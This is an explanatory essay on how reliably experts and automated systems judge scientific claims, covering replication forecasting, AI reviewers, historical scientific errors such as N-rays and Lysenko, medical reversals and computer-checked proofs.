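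Even with the same data, specialists often get different answers. In another part of SCORE, Aczel and 490 co-authors took 100 papers and gave the data and research question from each to at least five analysts, who each chose how to analyse them. Only 34% of the new results were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, the study's threshold for counting them as the same. The conclusions matched more often, with 74% of the analysts reaching the original one, 24% finding no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% finding the opposite.

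These analyses were all reasonable, so the published number was often one of several that the same data could have produced. A reviewer may check every step of the published analysis, find no mistake, and still not know that another competent analyst would have found no effect.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

If specialists could pick out weak findings without repeating the studies, that would save a lot of money. Some economists have used prediction markets to test whether they can. In these markets, people trade assets whose value depends on a future event. An asset might pay a dollar if a study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If it sells for 30 cents and a trader thinks the study has a 60% chance of replicating, she will buy, which pushes up the price. The final price serves as the group's estimate of the probability that the study will replicate.

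SCORE tried such markets, together with surveys that rewarded accurate forecasts, on about 3,000 papers. A second team had people discuss each claim in a structured way, then combined their estimates mathematically. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues checked both sets of forecasts against 37 replications. The markets and surveys were right about 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. When only one of two studies had replicated, each method gave that study the higher forecast about 76% of the time.

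An accuracy of 73% is better than guessing, but it comes from only 37 studies, and a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 87% could easily have produced it. Earlier projects found similar accuracy, which is somewhat reassuring.

The forecasters had an easier job than a journal's reviewers in one respect. They answered a single question, whether a result would recur, and their answers were right or wrong regardless of anyone's taste in research. Each forecast also combined many people's opinions, so we can't assume that one referee, reading alone, would do as well.

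### AI systems as forecasters and reviewers

SCORE also built three automated systems to predict replication, using methods such as markets populated by software traders. Rajtmajer and colleagues report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that the systems roughly reproduced the spread of human forecasts but failed to distinguish replicable claims from the others. SCORE began in 2019, and newer systems have done better.

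In 2025 the Center for Open Science began a public competition for automated forecasts of whether studies would replicate, and it has published the results of all three rounds. It scored the forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a successful replication as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

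| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat a score of 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate of the fifth of claims rated highest | 4 points above the lowest fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate of the fifth rated lowest | – | 33% | 29% |

Results in the third round may have been weaker partly because the subject changed. The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, slightly more than half of which replicated, while the third used claims from health research, of which only 46% did. Systems trained on the higher rate overestimated the chance that a claim would replicate. All these figures are for each team's best model, and a team that enters several models will sometimes have one that does well by luck.

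*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the automated systems' median accuracy rose from 51% in round 1 to 63% in round 2. The human forecasters scored higher, at 68% to 73%, but they judged a different and smaller set of claims. The best automated systems matched or beat some earlier attempts to predict the same claims, so people may no longer have the advantage.

AI systems that review papers are harder to assess, because researchers often compare their verdicts with those of human reviewers, who disagree with each other. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that this disagreement limits how closely any system can match them. If two specialists' scores for the same proposals correlate at 0.3, an AI model whose scores correlate just as weakly with a specialist's may be as good as the specialists, or better. A model that agreed very closely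 with reviewers might only have learned to imitate their preference for famous names. Checking a system's verdicts against planted errors or replication results is a fairer test.

There is some evidence that AI reviews catch real mistakes. Gehrunger reported that major errors in mathematics preprints fell after colleagues began checking their drafts with AI. But Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that authors can deceive such tools. This would be more dangerous than deceiving a human referee, because if a thousand journals use the same model, an author who discovers what it overlooks can get past all of them. A second review from the same model may not help.

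### More papers to review

Journals and conferences are interested in AI reviewers partly because they have so many papers to review. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its review committee to 28,000 people (Verma 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). That gave it more reviewers per paper, though presumably less experienced ones. Verma notes that graduate students and other junior researchers do much of this work unpaid.

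Growth in submissions doesn't necessarily make reviewing less consistent. Submissions to NeurIPS rose more than fivefold between the two experiments, yet the committees disagreed no more often in 2021 than in 2014. A fall in the share of submissions that are correct may be a bigger problem. In the earlier example of a fairly good referee, half of 1,000 submissions were correct, and so were about 82% of those the referee accepted. If another 1,000 arrive and only 10% of them are correct, the share of all accepted papers that are correct drops to 66%, even if the reviewing is as careful as before.

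AI-written papers aren't necessarily worse than human ones. In the study Torres described, raters gave AI-written work higher marks for rigour. But people can now produce a weak paper with very little effort, and somebody still has to read it. The Center for Open Science warns that evaluation will replace production as the limit on the growth of knowledge.

arXiv, the largest preprint server, where researchers post papers before review, responded this autumn by limiting each person to two submissions a month (Cutts, 2026, *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*). The limit restricts careful and careless authors alike, but nobody has to evaluate a paper to enforce it.

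### Clear failures and close calls

Specialists seem to be better at recognizing bad work than at ranking good work, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer grant applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. However, if most applications fall below the funding line, even reviewers who choose at random will agree more often about the poor ones. At NeurIPS in 2021, one committee rejected about 85% of the papers that the other rejected, compared with the 77% expected if decisions had been made at random.

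The papers' later citations are better evidence. Cortes and Lawrence counted them seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, those with lower scores tended to have fewer citations, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations measure influence, not correctness, but the pattern suggests that reviewers can recognize the weakest work and have little idea which of the better papers will be influential.

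Specialists may judge the very best work more reliably than this suggests. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees between them chose six papers for full talks, the highest honour. In each case the other committee also accepted the paper, but not for a talk. Six papers are too few to prove much, but the result fits the general pattern that reviewers disagree most about papers of middling quality.

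Forecasts of replication show how informative a specialist's opinion is when a claim isn't obviously good or bad. SCORE tested published findings, and about half (49%) replicated. If forecasters are right 73% of the time, both for findings that replicate and for those that don't, a finding they expect to replicate has about a 72% chance of doing so. That is clearly better than 49%, but more than a quarter of such findings would still fail to replicate.

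This is accurate enough to decide which findings to test first. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, including the economists Colin Camerer and Anna Dreber, used traders' forecasts to choose which experiments to repeat, and then repeated them.

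## When whole fields were wrong, what kept the error alive and what ended it?

An error that gets past three referees usually damages one paper, but occasionally a mistake spreads so widely that many of the people who would normally catch it believe it. Five well-known examples, in physics, geology, medicine, plant breeding and psychiatry, lasted from about two years to more than fifty.

### N-rays

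In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in the French city of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. The claim was plausible, since physicists had discovered X-rays and radioactivity within the previous eight years. N-rays supposedly came from most materials, including the human body, and made a weak spark or a faintly glowing screen look slightly brighter. About 120 scientists, many of them French, reported the effect in some 300 papers.

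Observers usually had to detect the rays by eye, at the limit of what people can see in the dark, and they knew when the rays were supposed to be present. Lord Kelvin in Britain and Otto Lummer and Heinrich Rubens in Germany looked for the rays and saw nothing. Believers could reply that these men's eyes were not sensitive enough.

In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and described the visit in a letter to *Nature*. Hines reprints the letter in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*. When Wood could see no change in the spark, his hosts blamed his eyes, so he asked them to watch the screen and call out whenever he put his hand in the path of the rays. They never got it right, and they reported changes while his hand was still. An aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, but when Wood removed it in the dark, the bright and dark bands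 stayed where they were. He also replaced a steel file, supposed to give off rays, with a similarly shaped piece of wood. His colleague still saw a dim clock face brighten when Wood held it up.

Popular accounts reduce all this to the missing prism. Many add that an assistant saw Wood putting the prism back, thought he was removing it, and then reported no rays. The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Blondlot and N-rays* repeats this scene, which does not appear in Wood's letter. But it corrects a worse myth, that the exposure drove Blondlot to madness and death. Blondlot kept his professorship for another six years, lived to 81, and still believed in N-rays in 1926.

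Wood went to France because so many skilled physicists had already failed to find N-rays, so he did not end the affair alone. But each earlier failure showed only that one more person couldn't see the rays, while Wood tested the people who said they could. Hines reports that afterwards the French Academy of Sciences received only one more paper confirming the rays, and that by 1905 hardly anyone outside Nancy believed in them. The Spectator (1907) reported a French admission that the British and German critics had been right.

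Blondlot could have settled the matter himself. In his letter, Wood proposed sealing wet paper, which supposedly blocked the rays, into one screen and dry paper into an identical one. Someone who didn't know which was which would then take a dozen photographs. A French journal later suggested a similar test with sealed boxes. Blondlot declined, saying that the phenomena were too delicate and that people should form their own opinions.

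### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. Most geologists thought that continents stayed where they were, and most in the United States still thought so until the 1960s. Yet much of Wegener's evidence was easy to understand. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and geologists had found similar fossils and rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic.

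Several geologists proposed mechanisms for continental drift in the following years, and the British geologist Arthur Holmes came close to the modern one. He argued that radioactivity heats the rock beneath the crust and makes it circulate slowly, rising under mid-ocean ridges, sinking at deep trenches and carrying the continents along. Geologists read and cited his papers widely. In *Continental Drift*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes writes that the usual explanation for the rejection, that nobody could say what would move a continent, is false.

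Other accounts, including one that Pellegrini (2019) quotes, still partly blame the lack of a convincing mechanism and a rigorous test. The criticism about the test is reasonable, because Wegener thought that old longitude readings showed Greenland moving away from Europe by several metres a year, which is hundreds of times too fast.

Oreskes argues that American geologists were hostile to continental drift because of commitments they had made before they heard of Wegener. They believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have started with his conclusion. They also interpreted the past by assuming it had worked like the present. But if the continents had once been arranged differently, a fossil animal might not indicate the climate that similar animals live in today.

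Their third commitment was to a theory they had used successfully. Mountains float on the denser rock below them, and two theories explained how. John Pratt proposed that mountains consist of lighter rock, while George Airy proposed that the crust under them is thicker and has deep roots, like an iceberg. The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie adopted Pratt's theory, assumed that the floating columns of rock all reached the same depth, and used this to predict measurements across the United States very precisely. But drifting continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which Pratt's theory did not allow, so the Americans kept the theory and rejected drift.

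The matching fossils still needed an explanation. In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, proposed that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. The fossils were the only evidence for these bridges. Like the film studio that flat-earthers imagined to explain the midnight Sun, a bridge that had sunk without trace could explain any match, but many geologists accepted the idea.

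Historians disagree about how united the opposition to continental drift was. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the common story that a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists turned Americans against Wegener. Europeans were more open to drift, and *Mapping (very) social epistemology* cites the philosopher Peter Vickers for the view that the scientific community may never have united against it.

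New evidence reopened the question. In the 1950s, British physicists studying the magnetism of old rocks found that either the continents or the magnetic poles had moved, and comparisons between India and Australia suggested that the continents had. In the early 1960s, the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that new sea floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and Lawrence Morley in Canada, saw how to test his idea. Molten rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it hardens, and the field reverses from time to time. If the sea floor spreads, it should carry stripes of alternating magnetism parallel to the ridge.

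The Earth's magnetic field last reversed about 780,000 years ago. If the sea floor moves away from a ridge at 2 centimetres a year on each side, the first change in the rock's magnetic direction should lie about 16 kilometres from the ridge. Earlier reversals should appear further out, in the same order on both sides. People who believed in sunken land bridges had no reason to expect these stripes. By 1966, data from sea-floor surveys that the US Navy had funded for military reasons had confirmed them.

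### Stomach ulcers

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers of the stomach and duodenum (the first part of the intestine) on excess acid caused by stress, diet or heredity. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* lists this among cases of mistaken expert consensus. Most doctors also thought that bacteria could not live in stomach acid, although pathologists had occasionally reported seeing them in the stomach since the nineteenth century. In 1954 an American doctor, Eddy Palmer, found none in biopsies from more than a thousand patients, probably because he used a stain that shows them poorly.

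A successful treatment helped keep the theory alive. Cimetidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, came on the market in the 1970s and healed most ulcers. The ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking it, but this looked like a reason to stay on the drug. Doctors were right that acid contributes to ulcers, so their treatment worked well enough to hide what they had missed.

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, began seeing spiral bacteria in stomach biopsies in 1979. He and Barry Marshall, a younger doctor, then examined 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in almost everyone with an ulcer. In 1983, reviewers for an Australian gastroenterology meeting accepted 56 of 67 abstracts but rejected Marshall's. *The Lancet* published the full study the next year.

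In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach but no ulcer. This showed that the bacteria could make one healthy person ill, but not that they cause ulcers. Doubt was reasonable, because most infected people never get an ulcer and the bacteria might have moved into stomachs that were already damaged. In the popular version of the story, Marshall proved his point by drinking the culture and then waited years for a stubborn profession to admit it. *Mapping (very) social epistemology* instead describes the profession's response as "mixed and arguably appropriate", citing a reassessment by Atwood.

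Trials resolved the doubt. In one that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, 100 patients with duodenal ulcers received either cimetidine or a bismuth compound, each with an antibiotic or a placebo. Within a year, 84% of healed ulcers came back in patients whose bacteria survived the treatment, compared with 21% in patients whose bacteria were gone. Other groups found much the same, and in 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers. Ten years from first publication to official advice is not especially slow when each trial needs a year of follow-up.

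### Lysenko's genetics

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet plant breeder, denied that genes exist and claimed that breeders could change a plant's heredity by changing its environment. He said he could turn winter wheat into spring wheat by exposing it to different temperatures. Much of his evidence came from questionnaires that collective farms filled in, with no proper comparison plots. Geneticists inside and outside the Soviet Union had strong evidence against him, and the Soviet geneticists were among the best in the world.

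Lysenko won through political support. Stalin's government wanted better harvests quickly, and Lysenko promised them, while geneticists said breeding a new variety would take years. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities then fired geneticists, and officials closed their laboratories.

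Historians have corrected two parts of the usual story about Lysenko. The famine of 1932 and 1933 resulted from the seizure of farms and grain. Lysenko is sometimes blamed for it, but he had little power then. Marxist theory also mattered less than people often assume. The historian Kirill Rossianov found that Stalin removed several references to "bourgeois" biology when he corrected Lysenko's 1948 report. Beside Lysenko's claim that all science depends on social class, Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha!!! And what about mathematics?"

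The evidence against Lysenko had been good enough all along, and no experiment ended his dominance. The government needed physicists for its nuclear weapons, and in the 1950s they sheltered some geneticists in their own institutes. In 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov publicly opposed the election of one of Lysenko's allies to the Academy of Sciences. Lysenko kept the support of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev until Khrushchev lost power that October. The next year, a commission inspected Lysenko's experimental farm and found that its cows were giving less milk than before he began his breeding programme.

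Most geneticists knew that Lysenko was wrong. But a Soviet student in 1950 who looked up the majority view, as Grundmann recommends, would have found that almost all professors and textbooks supported him.

### Candidate genes for depression

Depression runs in families, so in the 1990s psychiatrists began to look for the genes responsible. Because reading a whole genome was far too expensive, they picked "candidate" genes that seemed biologically relevant, such as the gene for a protein that recycles serotonin, the brain chemical that many antidepressants act on. In 1996 a study of 505 people reported that a variant of this gene explained 3% to 4% of the differences between people in anxiety-related traits.

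In the best-known study, published in 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues followed 847 New Zealanders and reported that the variant made people more vulnerable to stress. Only about 130 of them had been through at least four stressful events. Within that group, 33% of people with the short form of the gene became depressed, compared with 17% of people without it. Hundreds of papers on the gene followed.

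Whether a study that size can find anything depends on how large the effect is. If a gene explains a share *v* of the variation in a trait, the number of people needed to detect it 80% of the time, at the usual threshold of significance, is about

*n* = 7.85 / *v*.

Detecting a gene that explains 3% of the variation takes about 260 people, so the early studies were a sensible size for the effects they reported. Later studies of whole genomes showed that a typical variant linked to depression explains about 0.01%, which takes about 78,000 people to detect. A study of 847 people would get a significant result about 6% of the time for such a variant, and 5% of the time for a gene with no effect. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a positive result is almost no evidence that the gene has an effect.

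Researchers could still produce many positive results by trying other genes, other measures of stress or other groups of people, and journals preferred to publish positive results. In 2011, Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reported on the first ten years of psychiatric research into how genes and environments interact. They found that 96% of studies with a new finding had a significant result, compared with only 27% of replication attempts. Pooling the studies carries over any bias in what gets published, and it did not settle the argument either. One analysis in 2009 found no sign that the serotonin gene made people more vulnerable to stress, and a larger one in 2011 found that it did.

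In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes in samples of 62,000 to 443,000 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the commonly studied variants affected depression, alone or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

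Many geneticists had given up on candidate genes years earlier, so the paper mostly confirmed what they already thought. Another 2019 study, of about 800,000 people, linked 102 genetic variants to depression, each with a tiny effect. Some people were therefore wrong to conclude from the candidate-gene paper that depression has no genetic basis.

### How long correction took

| Error | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years | What settled it |
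|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays exist | 1903, Blondlot's announcement | 1905, few believers outside Nancy | 2 | Blind tests of the people who saw the rays |
| Continents don't move | 1912, Wegener's proposal | 1966–68, magnetic stripes and plate tectonics | about 55 | A precise prediction that came true |
| Bacteria don't cause ulcers | 1984, paper in *The Lancet* | 1994, official advice to use antibiotics | 10 | Clinical trials |
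| Genes don't exist (Soviet Union) | 1948, ban on genetics | 1965, Lysenko loses control | 17 | A change of government |
| Candidate genes affect depression | 1996, first well-known study | 2019, Border and colleagues | 23 | Samples hundreds of times larger |

The lengths depend on where the clock starts. Counting from Palmer's biopsies in 1954, the error about ulcers lasted 40 years.

A long delay isn't always a sign of bad judgement. Blondlot could have run Wood's tests on himself in 1903. But nobody in 1912 could survey the magnetism of the ocean floor, and nobody in 1996 could afford to read the genes of 400,000 people. Geologists and psychiatrists could have been less confident in the meantime, but they could not have settled their questions much sooner.

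### How often is an accepted view wrong?

We can't tell from five cases how common such errors are, because we know only about the errors that somebody caught. If it takes 20 years to catch half of all errors, half of those made in 2006 are still undiscovered. Lists of known errors therefore include too many that were corrected quickly, and the typical delay is probably longer than the table suggests.

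People who retell these cases also choose the ones that make good stories. Scott Alexander checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists who were ridiculed and later proved right, and was not very impressed (*Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, Slate Star Codex). Such a list also leaves out everyone who was ridiculed and wrong. In *Defending science in a post-fact era* (Radsken, 2019), Oreskes says that "sometimes renegades are right, but most of the time they are just renegades".

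Medicine offers something closer to a base rate, because researchers often run trials of treatments that doctors already use. In *A Decade of Reversal*, Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. They found 1,344 that tested a medical practice, including 363 that tested an established one. They counted a "reversal" when a better study found that an established practice was no better than doing less or using an older treatment.

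Of the 363 articles, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) supported it and the rest were inconclusive. One practice reversed in those years was very tight control of blood sugar in intensive care, which many hospitals had adopted after a promising trial in 2001. A 2009 trial of about 6,100 patients found that 27.5% of those under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the others.

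Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) found 396 reversals in more than 3,000 randomized trials from three leading journals. That is only about 13%, but the total includes trials of new treatments, which make up most trials. Counted the same way, Prasad and colleagues' figure would be 146 out of 1,344, or 11%, so the two surveys agree fairly well.

The failure rate among all medical practices is probably well below the surveys' 40%. Researchers test established practices that they have begun to doubt, not ones like setting a broken leg, and a famous journal may prefer a surprising result. Still, doctors were using the tested treatments routinely, and the treatments failed about as often as they held up when somebody checked them carefully. Many had come into use without a good trial, based on a plausible mechanism or a small study, much like the candidate genes.

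### Does past failure make present theories doubtful?

Many philosophers argued that a theory that predicts and explains a great deal must be at least roughly true, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan replied with a list of theories that had been successful but were false. Physicists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, for example, and Pierre-Simon Laplace used that theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory we still accept, there were about six whose central objects turned out not to exist. If so, success is a poor sign of truth. Other philosophers developed this into the "pessimistic induction", which predicts that most of today's successful theories are probably false because most past ones were.

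Peter Lewis, another philosopher, objected in 2001 that this ignores the base rate, the share of all theories that are true. The fairly good referee described earlier accepted mostly wrong claims when only 10% of submissions were correct. In the same way, if very few early theories were true, most of the successful ones would have been false, even if success was as good a sign of truth then as it is now. Most successful theories today could still be true if many more modern theories are true. A long list of past failures is therefore compatible with reliable science today, but Lewis's argument doesn't show that the share of true theories has risen.

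Three of the five cases, N-rays, Lysenko's crops and candidate genes, give Laudan's argument little support. They never had the kind of success he was writing about, because their results disappeared whenever somebody ran a proper test. The geologists' case supports him better. The success of Hayford and Bowie's precise predictions convinced American geologists of their theory, which correctly held that mountains float but turned out to be wrong about how. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* (2022) argues more generally that success shows a hypothesis is at least partly true, but that we can tell which part only in hindsight. The Americans kept the wrong part and used it against Wegener.

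Vickers accepts that false theories can produce clever predictions. Branch's review *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2024) mentions one of his examples, the anatomist J. F. Meckel, who correctly predicted gill slits in embryos from a mistaken theory of how embryos develop. Vickers therefore looks at the scientists instead of the evidence for a theory. He thinks a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientists are willing to call it an established fact, without hedging, and their community includes a substantial diversity of perspectives. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), Vickers also requires the community to be large and international, and says that no claim that met these conditions has ever been overturned.

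Four of the five errors clearly fail his test. Physicists in Britain and Germany doubted N-rays from the start. Geologists in Europe and South Africa defended continental drift throughout. Support for Lysenko was neither international nor freely given. Critics of candidate-gene studies were publishing in leading journals by 2009.

Ulcers are a harder case. In 1975 hardly any specialist thought that bacteria caused them. Vickers could reply, probably correctly, that doctors regarded the cause as unsettled and would not have called stress or acid the whole explanation "an established fact". It is less clear whether they would have called it an established fact that bacteria cannot live in the human stomach. Nobody asked them, so we can't be sure that fewer than 95% would have agreed.

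The same problem affects most of the historical record. Vickers has to estimate what share of scientists would have called a claim a fact in 1850 or 1920, already knowing which claims survived. He can also usually argue that an overturned consensus fails his second condition because the community wasn't diverse enough. Branch notes that Vickers excludes nineteenth-century physics partly because about 99% of physicists were men, but never defines "perspectives" or shows that these physicists had too few of them.

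It also matters how many claims have met the conditions and then faced a serious test. If none of *n* independent claims has failed, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 10% for 30 claims and 0.1% for 3,000. Vickers believes that the number of tested claims is very large. Some claims have clearly been tested in this way. For example, geologists agreed that continents move before anyone could observe it directly, and The Conversation's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* points out that instruments can now track the motion as it happens.

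In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid guessing at present-day consensus by asking scientists directly. They e-mailed about 20,000 scientists in 12 countries the statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and about a third replied. Scientists had agreed on that within months, so a strong consensus doesn't always take decades. But few new findings attract that much attention, and Vickers's conditions can't help with a claim most specialists have no opinion on yet. He intends them only to identify safe claims, and a claim that fails them may still be true, as continental drift was in 1930.

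### What a sound consensus looks like

Oreskes also judges a consensus by the community behind it, but she asks how its members reached agreement. In her book *Why Trust Science?* she gives two grounds for trust. Scientists spend their working lives studying the world, and they criticize one another's claims in seminars, in peer review, and later when they try to build on published work. In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an extract from the book, she argues that this criticism keeps any one person's biases from deciding the outcome. It works better if the critics differ from one another, because their opinions are then closer to being conditionally independent.

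Oreskes tested this account on five errors, including the American rejection of continental drift and the eugenics movement. According to Kuykendall (2022), in *Naomi Oreskes, Why trust science?*, she found warning signs that people could have seen at the time, such as disagreement among informed experts, weak evidence, or data that nobody had considered. One of her cases, a nineteenth-century theory that higher education harmed women by using up their limited energy, relied on a study of seven women. Oreskes concludes that in most such cases scientists had never reached a real consensus.

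Kuykendall adds a hypothetical case to show why the evidence alone is not enough. If all the researchers who studied second-hand smoke worked for tobacco companies and agreed that it was harmless, an outsider should wait for researchers with other funding to confirm the finding, even if the studies looked sound.

Disagreement is an unreliable warning sign, however, because correct theories have critics too. Some scientists rejected plate tectonics long after the evidence had established it, and a few still deny that HIV causes AIDS. Oreskes counts only dissent that is backed by evidence, and Levy would say that a novice can't tell which dissent that is. Other warning signs are easier for outsiders to see. In 1904 a reader who knew no physics could have noticed that the N-ray reports came mostly from one country, and in 1948 anyone outside the Soviet Union could see that Lysenko's critics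 were losing their jobs.

Candidate-gene research had few of these outward signs. The researchers worked in many countries, published in good journals and were free to criticize one another. In 2011, a psychiatrist would have found hundreds of papers on the serotonin gene, and the newest pooled analysis supported the theory. But attempts to repeat such findings had succeeded about one time in four, and knowing that would have given her more reason to worry.

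## What makes a claim hard to check, and is checking easier than discovering?

N-rays were much easier to test than the candidate genes for depression. Wood discredited N-rays in one visit to Nancy, while psychiatrists took more than twenty years to give up on the candidate genes. How well people judge a claim depends a great deal on the kind of claim, and psychologists have learned some of the reasons by comparing professions.

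### Feedback and decisive tests

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses and others whose quick judgements are often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed, but agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The expert's observations must reliably predict what will happen, and she must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn the connection. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before a blood test shows it, because infections produce recurring signs and nurses soon find out whether they were right. Professional share pickers also get feedback, but hardly anything they can observe reliably predicts which shares will do well.

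Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to be good at predicting which patients on a ward would get typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself.

*Competence in Experts* (1992), James Shanteau's review of research on many professions, found that weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters generally judged well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers generally judged badly. People in the first group mostly see similar problems repeatedly and find out how they did, whereas those in the second mostly have to predict human behaviour and often never learn the outcome. A parole officer who advises against releasing a prisoner won't discover whether the prisoner would have stayed out of trouble. Similarly, a referee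 who rejects a paper may never learn whether that was the right decision.

Even when the outcome is known, people may disagree about what it shows. From the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts' forecasts were less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue, and that specialists did hardly better than well-informed people from other fields. Many experts who were wrong said their prediction had almost come true, or would later.

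Tetlock later helped run forecasting tournaments where every question had a deadline and exact wording, so nobody could argue afterwards about who had been right. The best forecasters one year mostly stayed well ahead the next, which luck can't explain. Most of the questions were about events less than a year away, so they were probably easier as well as clearer.

### Noise, poor measures and cheating

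People learn little from feedback that depends heavily on chance. Small studies of the serotonin gene, for instance, seemed to give clear results that much larger studies didn't confirm.

Measuring something precisely doesn't help much if it's the wrong thing to measure. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, the premature ventricular contractions that Hardwig had, because survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die. The drugs clearly reduced the number of extra beats, so a doctor who checked each patient's heart trace would have thought the treatment was working. But when a large American trial counted deaths, it found that by 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

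A good test can also fail because the party being tested has prepared for it. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the official emissions test and cut nitrogen oxides during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and the test would have worked on a manufacturer that didn't know the procedure. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable equipment while driving the cars on the road.

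### Long proofs

Longer arguments are also harder to check. If a mathematician gets 99.9% of steps right, a proof of 100 steps has a 90% chance of containing no mistake, but a proof of 5,000 steps has less than a 1% chance. Many mistakes are easy to repair, but a reader has to find them first.

Mathematics shows the effect of length clearly, because proofs involve no noisy data and every step either follows or doesn't. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof was about 250 pages long and relied on about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After four years they were 99% certain it was correct, but they couldn't check all the calculations and had "run out of energy". The journal published the proof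 in 2005. Hales had meanwhile begun translating it into a form that a computer could check, and he and more than twenty collaborators finished in 2014.

Hales's referees at least understood what he was doing. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that sums like 3 + 5³ = 2⁷ are rare. The three numbers in this sum are 3, 125 and 128, and the product of the different primes that divide them, 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, is much smaller than 128.

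Mochizuki's papers used a theory he had built largely alone, and few people were willing to spend the years needed to learn it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him for a week and concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12, had a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified and misunderstood his theory. A journal he edits published the papers in 2021, though he took no part in the decision. Most number theorists outside his circle remained unconvinced. For other mathematicians, the theory was nearly one of Nguyen's cognitive islands.

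Scholze also had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind the proof checker. A team led by Johan Commelin checked the proof by computer without fully understanding it, and found only minor errors. The same presentation lists Mochizuki's theory among the subjects of Lean projects, so a computer may eventually settle that dispute.

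### What a proof checker does

Lean checks each step of a proof with a small program, which Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Length is no longer much of an obstacle, because the kernel checks the last step as reliably as the first, and a persuasive style doesn't affect the result.

The drawback of formalizing a proof is that authors must prove things no human reader would question. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes a short, well-known proof that relies on a computer being able to combine some strings of zeros and ones quickly. He considers this so obvious that he left it out of his own account of the proof, but it is very complicated to formalize. Few mathematicians had the patience for such work before AI systems began to do it.

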